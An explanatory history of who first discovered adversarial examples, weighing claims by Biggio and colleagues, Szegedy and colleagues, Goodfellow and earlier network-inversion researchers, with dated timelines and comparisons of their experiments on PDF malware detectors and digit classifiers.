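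By contrast, the winning paper's citation mentions parallel work. The paper, by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, introduced the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data like its training examples. ICLR noted that Danilo Rezende and others had proposed a similar idea at the same time and published it at ICML in 2014. The chairs were therefore willing to acknowledge a parallel discovery at another conference, at least when both papers came from deep learning. The three-sentence citation doesn't show whether they were unaware of the security paper or considered its result too different to count as the same idea.

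Biggio and colleagues presented their evasion paper at ECML PKDD in 2013. A decade later, the conference gave its own award for papers from that year to a paper by Kendrick Boyd, Kevin Eng and David Page on estimating the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a classifier finds rare cases (ECML PKDD, 2023). Each conference considered only papers from its own past meetings, so no committee had to choose between the two evasion papers of 2013.

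## The dispute over who was first, claim by claim

The participants disagree less than the word "dispute" suggests. Biggio and Roli call the two gradient methods of 2013 a parallel discovery, and Goodfellow, who helped write the deep-learning paper, calls them concurrent. They differ over when the wider field began and over who was first on some narrower points, such as showing that an input made to fool one classifier can also fool another. These claims have to be judged separately, and on several of them neither group has the better case.

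### The case against 2014

Biggio and Roli made their case in *Wild Patterns*, posted in December 2017. They wrote that the "primary misconception" about adversarial machine learning is its start date, "which is not 2014". They cited eleven papers, eight from computer security and three from computer vision, that in their view implied the 2014 date by concentrating on deep networks. They named nobody who had argued for that date, and it seems to have spread through what authors left out of their papers.

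Their evidence is the earlier literature, starting with the spam-filter papers of 2004 and 2005 and the classification of attacks that Barreno and co-authors published in 2006. They also point to events such as AISec, a yearly workshop on artificial intelligence and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017 and so had met six times before 2014. This evidence shows that the field did not begin in 2014, because by then it had its own workshops and a ten-year-old literature. Dating the deep-learning paper to 2013, or even to 2011, would not change that.

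Biggio and Roli also accuse later researchers of rediscovering what security researchers already knew. They are criticizing the work that followed the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, not the paper itself. In their introduction, they write of "re-discovering well-known phenomena", but later in the survey they say the phenomena were known only "to some extent", a milder claim that fits their examples better.

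For example, Biggio and Roli cite the 2013 evasion paper, the 2014 attack on PDFrate and a recent paper of their own about the iCub robot as earlier uses of the projected gradient descent attack. The oldest appeared only three months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, so the method was hardly well known by then, but it came years before the version that deep-learning researchers usually cite.

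Another example concerns distillation, a defence that left a network with almost no usable gradient. Researchers defeated it by attacking a smoother surrogate classifier, a technique Biggio and Roli trace to their own limited-knowledge attacks of 2013. Those attacks used surrogates because the attacker had limited knowledge of the target. When the target's score was too flat to follow, Biggio and colleagues instead added the mimicry term. The PDFrate study is a closer precedent because it used a smooth SVM as a surrogate for a random forest that had no useful gradient.

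Biggio and Roli also compare adversarial training with the 2004 spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues, which they say was repeatedly retrained on simulated attacks. The comparison is loose, because the filter accounted for possible disguises when it scored a message, whereas adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data.

Robust optimisation is a better example. It trains a classifier against the worst change that an attacker could make to the training examples within a fixed limit. If the classifier has a linear score with weights w₁ to wₙ, and the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the worst change moves the score by

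ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Biggio and Roli cite a 2009 proof by Huan Xu and others that training a linear SVM against bounded changes of this kind is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The same calculation explains why the fast gradient sign method of 2014 works so well on linear models. In this case, deep-learning researchers returned to a problem for which others already had a theorem, though only for linear classifiers.

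### Statements by Goodfellow, Szegedy and Carlini

Goodfellow's notes for a 2018 lecture at a security workshop contain the clearest statement from the deep-learning side. He describes the gradient attacks on neural networks as "concurrent work happening at roughly the same time", and adds that Biggio and colleagues published theirs "earlier in 2013", while the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared online late that year. Goodfellow was one of the later paper's seven authors, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the other group's claim. The lecture came about six months after the survey *Wild Patterns*, but he does not mention the survey, so it is unclear whether he was responding to it.

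He instead credits Szegedy with the moment when the deep-learning community "first started to pay attention" to surprising mistakes on inputs outside the usual test distribution. This is about as close as any participant comes to defending the later start date, and it is a claim about when researchers paid attention. Biggio and Roli accept it, writing that the subject has attracted considerable attention "since 2014". They counted more than 150 papers posted on arXiv in the two years before their survey.

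Szegedy does not argue with Biggio's group in the interview in which he dates his discovery to 2011. Scale AI introduces him there as the person who "discovered adversarial examples" and mentions no one else. In the published highlights, he complains only about his own delay and the paper's title, and doesn't claim to have been ahead of other researchers.

Nicholas Carlini belonged to neither group, but he and David Wagner wrote one of the eight security papers that Biggio and Roli criticised for implying the 2014 date. Seven months after the survey, Carlini (2018) published a reading list for newcomers to "evasion attacks on machine learning systems (i.e., adversarial examples)", and put the security paper at the top of the preliminary reading. A copy at Durham University, Carlini's *Adversarial example paper list*, shows the paper by Szegedy and colleagues second and the one by Goodfellow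 and colleagues third. This is the order of publication, so a student who follows the list starts with work from before 2014. Carlini gives no reason for the order, and it is not a ruling on priority.

### What the dates support

Some of the dates come from published records and others from memory.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Szegedy finds the effect in neural networks | His recollection |
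| 2012 | Yoshua Bengio mentions the work in an e-mail to Goodfellow | Goodfellow's statement; he did not publish the e-mail |
| Early 2013 | Šrndić and Laskov report that an RBF SVM resists mimicry, which prompts the gradient attack | The paper itself; the link is Biggio and Roli's recollection |
| 23–27 September 2013 | Biggio and colleagues present the gradient attack at ECML PKDD | Conference proceedings |
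| 21 December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues post their first version | arXiv record |
| January 2014 | Biggio and others post a chapter that explains the gradient attack | arXiv record |
| 19 February 2014 | Szegedy and colleagues post their third revision | arXiv record |
| April 2014 | Szegedy and colleagues present the paper at ICLR | Conference record |
| August 2017 | Biggio and colleagues post the 2013 paper | arXiv record |

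By publication, Biggio and colleagues were first by about twelve weeks.

The recollections suggest that Szegedy made the discovery first. Even the 2012 e-mail is older than the PDF paper that, by Biggio and Roli's account, led them to try a gradient. Šrndić and Laskov, who wrote the PDF paper, also co-wrote the gradient paper, so the others may have known of the PDF result before it was published. Biggio and colleagues must have submitted their paper some months before the September conference, so they probably did most of the work in the first half of 2013.

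The recollections are still weak support for a priority claim. A date of 2011 doesn't show how many images Szegedy had altered, on what network, or how small the changes were, and nobody outside his circle could have checked or used a result he hadn't published. The same is true of an unpublished e-mail. But the recollections do make it very unlikely that his group took the idea from the security paper, because if either is accurate, the work was under way before that paper existed.

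The timeline in *Wild Patterns* counts only peer-reviewed publication, as its caption explains, so the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appears under 2014. Google's record of the paper has the same year. The rule treats both groups alike, and it makes the late posting of the security paper irrelevant, but it also makes a gap of twelve weeks look like a year. The survey's main text uses 2014 too, without repeating the caption's explanation.

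### Evasion before 2013

Spammers were evading learned classifiers in practice before either group, and Dalvi and colleagues published an analysis of such evasion in 2004. Biggio and Roli call the altered spam messages the first "adversarial examples" against linear spam filters. That label is accurate only under the later, broad definition of the term.

They also mention an even earlier case, in which Tsutomu Matsumoto and others made fake fingerprints from plastic-like materials to fool biometric recognition systems. This is a doubtful candidate for the first evasion attack, because a fake finger copies the print of someone the system should accept, so the system can match the print correctly and still admit the wrong person. The spammer's trick is closer to the attacks of 2013, because it exploits the position of the filter's decision boundary.

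### Network inversion

Research from the 1980s complicates the claim to the first gradient attack on a nonlinear classifier. In August 1992, a reader of an online discussion group asked for references on network inversion, which means finding an input that makes a trained network produce a chosen output. Alexander Linden, a researcher at a German national laboratory, replied with a short history and a long bibliography. *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992) described the method as gradient descent in input space and traced it to R. J. Williams in 1986. Williams had trained a network on a collection of English words and their pronunciations, then sent the error backwards through it to the input layer.

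Linden had developed the same method independently with Jörg Kindermann. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, start with some input x and a target output t, and change x step by step to reduce the squared error

‖f(x) − t‖²,

where f(x) is the network's output and the weights stay fixed. With the constant c in the method of Szegedy and colleagues set to zero, and the squared error as the loss, their search becomes network inversion, apart from the limits on pixel values. An attack like that of Biggio and colleagues also comes close to inversion if the attacker has no distance limit and leaves out the mimicry term. What both groups added to the older calculation was a way to keep the altered input near the original.

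The calculation was also known to specialists. DeMers (1992), replying to Linden in the same discussion, wrote that sending errors back to the inputs was "pretty well known in the control literature". In that field, a network predicts what a machine will do after a given action, and inverting the network finds an action that should produce the desired result.

DeMers also pointed out that many inputs normally give the same output. For a smooth function with n inputs and m outputs, the inputs that share an output generally form a surface with n − m dimensions. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten independent outputs would have surfaces of 774 dimensions, so it would treat a great many images identically. Linden and Kindermann also noted that the result of an inversion depends on its starting point. If an inversion starts at a picture of a 3 and aims for the output "7", it has a huge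 set of possible endpoints, some of which may lie very close to the 3.

Linden came close to saying so. In his 1992 history, he wrote that inversion makes it easy to generate "counterexamples", which lie "very near at the class boundaries". He added that a person could then label them correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundaries. He credited this observation to his 1989 paper with Kindermann. That paper's abstract lists testing network reliability among the uses of inversion. He also listed work from 1990 in which Jenq-Neng Hwang and others built a training method on the idea. The procedure closely resembles adversarial training, as well as the hard-negative mining to which Szegedy and colleagues compared their examples.

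However, an input near a network's boundary need not be near an ordinary example. A scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8 may lie close to the boundary, and people would hesitate over it too. Linden's procedure needed a person to supply the correct label, whereas Szegedy and colleagues could reuse the original photograph's label because the altered version looked the same. Linden doesn't report that the counterexamples looked like correctly classified inputs, or how far they were from any.

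The gradient calculation dates from the 1980s, and its use to find a nonlinear network's mistakes probably does too, but none of this early work involved an attacker. Biggio and colleagues have the earliest documented claim to a gradient-based evasion attack on a nonlinear classifier, in which an opponent wants a malicious file accepted and can make only limited changes to it.

### Neural networks, shallow and deep

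Biggio and colleagues were also the first of the two groups to publish an attack on a neural network, in their PDF experiments. Goodfellow described the two groups' discoveries of attacks "against neural networks" as concurrent, so he did not treat the security paper as only about SVMs.

Szegedy and colleagues published the first attack on a deep network, since the networks in the PDF experiments had only one hidden layer. Biggio and Roli argue that the field is older, but they cite Szegedy and colleagues for "the discovery of adversarial examples against deep networks".

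Network inversion makes it a little harder to say what counts as "deep". According to Linden, he and Sebastian Thrun extended inversion in 1990 to recurrent networks, which take their own outputs as inputs at the next time step. They unfolded the network in time, so that each time step became another layer the gradient had to pass through. But nobody has presented this as an attack on a deep classifier, and Linden describes the later uses of inversion over time as planning and control.

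### Images and the MNIST claim

Spammers were altering images to get past filters long before 2013. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures. Defenders responded with lists of known images and software that extracted the text. The spammers then covered the pictures with random noise that was easy to see and was meant to defeat both defenses. Filters that learned from the visual features of spam images came only later.

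Earlier academic work had also dealt with digits. Biggio and colleagues modelled their MNIST task on *Nightmare at Test Time*, a 2006 paper by Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis about training classifiers to withstand the deletion of features, which on a digit means blanking out pixels. So the general idea of an opponent who tampers with an image after training was at least seven years old in 2013.

Biggio and colleagues still have a narrower claim to being first, because they published their gradient attack on an image, which pushed a 3 towards a 7, before the other group published its own. Linden mentions inversion experiments with handwritten digits from the late 1980s, but those were meant to detect the features a network relied on.

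*Wild Patterns* makes a stronger claim for the digit experiment, that it produced the first adversarial examples on MNIST "against nonlinear learning algorithms". But the classifier was a linear SVM, and the copy of the 2013 paper that the group posted in August 2017, four months before the survey, still describes it as linear. Biggio and Roli were most likely writing from memory and combined the paper's two experiments, since the nonlinear classifiers were in the PDF experiment.

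With that correction, the first published gradient attack on a nonlinear MNIST classifier is by Szegedy and colleagues. *Wild Patterns* credits this minor first to the wrong paper.

### Transfer

The two sides directly contradict each other about who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues in his lecture notes. Biggio and Roli credit the 2013 security paper, though they note that its surrogate used the same learning algorithm as the target and different data. The experiments in the two papers overlap only partly.

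| Were altered inputs tested on... | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier of the same type with different training data? | Yes, on PDF files | Yes, on digits |
| A network with different layer sizes? | No | Yes |
| A different kind of model, such as linear against multi-layer? | No | Yes |

For each target classifier and each split of the files, Biggio and colleagues trained five surrogates on files not used to train the target. The surrogates learned from the labels the target assigned to those files. Training them on the files' true labels instead gave similar results, which largely answers the objection that the surrogates were more copies of the target than independent classifiers.

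They were therefore the first to publish transfer between classifiers of the same type that had learned from separate data. Šrndić and Laskov had suggested earlier in 2013 that an attacker could use a surrogate in this way, but had not tried it. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to publish transfer between classifiers of different designs. This result is more surprising, because two SVMs that learn from similar files would naturally draw similar boundaries, while it is less obvious that a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers should make the same mistakes.

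Both later accounts claim too much. Goodfellow illustrates transfer with two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. Biggio and colleagues had tested this same case, in which two models of the same type are trained on different data. Given his own illustration and dates, Goodfellow should have credited the security paper with at least that form of transfer.

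Biggio and Roli qualify their claim properly in the historical part of *Wild Patterns*, but not in the part that describes attackers. There they discuss an attacker who doesn't know the target's learning algorithm and has to use a different one, and they say the 2013 paper "firstly" showed how attacks transfer "between learning algorithms". But in that paper the surrogate was always of the same type as the target. Szegedy and colleagues deserve the credit for showing transfer between types on digits, and the 2014 PDFrate study deserves it for showing this on a detector in public use.

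### Imperceptible changes and the name

Szegedy and colleagues have the best claim to being the first to make changes that people could hardly see. Biggio and Roli concede this too, describing the changes as "almost imperceptible to the human eye". The altered 3 in the security paper was not such a change, and nobody presented it as one.

In the ostrich experiment, the person and the network received the same pixels, and only the network's answer changed. The altered PDF files were arguably imperceptible too, but for a different reason. PDF software doesn't display comments in a file's code, so a person reading the document would see no difference even if a thousand were added.

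The term "adversarial example", in its technical sense, comes from the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow claims to have coined it, and Biggio and Roli have not challenged him. The word "adversarial" was already in use, since Dalvi and colleagues had published *Adversarial Classification* in 2004 and Lowd and Meek *Adversarial Learning* a year later. Linden's term "counterexamples" described something similar but never caught on. In 2017 Biggio and Roli offered "wild patterns" as another name for the same inputs, though they used "adversarial examples" through most of their survey.

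### Whether a shared algorithm is a shared discovery

Someone who credits Szegedy and colleagues alone could accept nearly everything above and still object that using the same algorithm doesn't amount to making the same discovery. People were startled by how small a change could fool the network, and the security paper contains no comparable result.

The history of network inversion lends this objection some support. If the algorithm were the discovery, most of the credit would go to Williams in 1986, and Biggio and colleagues would lose their claim along with Szegedy. According to Goodfellow, Szegedy's original experiment was close to an inversion that started from a photograph. Researchers had known how to do that calculation for about 25 years, but the result of doing it on a network that classified photographs well was new.

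However, surprise is an awkward basis for assigning credit because it depends on what people already believed, and the two fields started from different beliefs. Less than a year after the deep-learning paper appeared, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* presented that paper's result as roughly what one should expect from training on a finite set of images. It would be odd to consider the result less of a discovery because some readers found it unsurprising.

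The size of the change also depends partly on the data. In the formula for the worst change to a linear score, every feature contributes to the sum, so an attacker with more features can change each one less. The PDF experiments had about 100 features, and AlexNet had about 150,000 input values. If the average weight and the required fall in the score were the same in both, the change to each AlexNet input could be 1,500 times smaller. This is only a rough guide, because real weights differ and AlexNet isn't linear. But keyword counts must be whole numbers, so even a perfect attack on the PDF features could not have made changes nearly as faint as those that caused photographs to be classified as ostriches.

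With the digits, however, Biggio and colleagues could change pixels by very small amounts. Their paper shows the first altered 3 that the SVM labelled as a 7, which the attack produced well before it had used its full budget. They could have measured how little that image differed from the original and repeated the test on other digits, but they were looking for a more confident mistake, so they let the attack run to 500 iterations.
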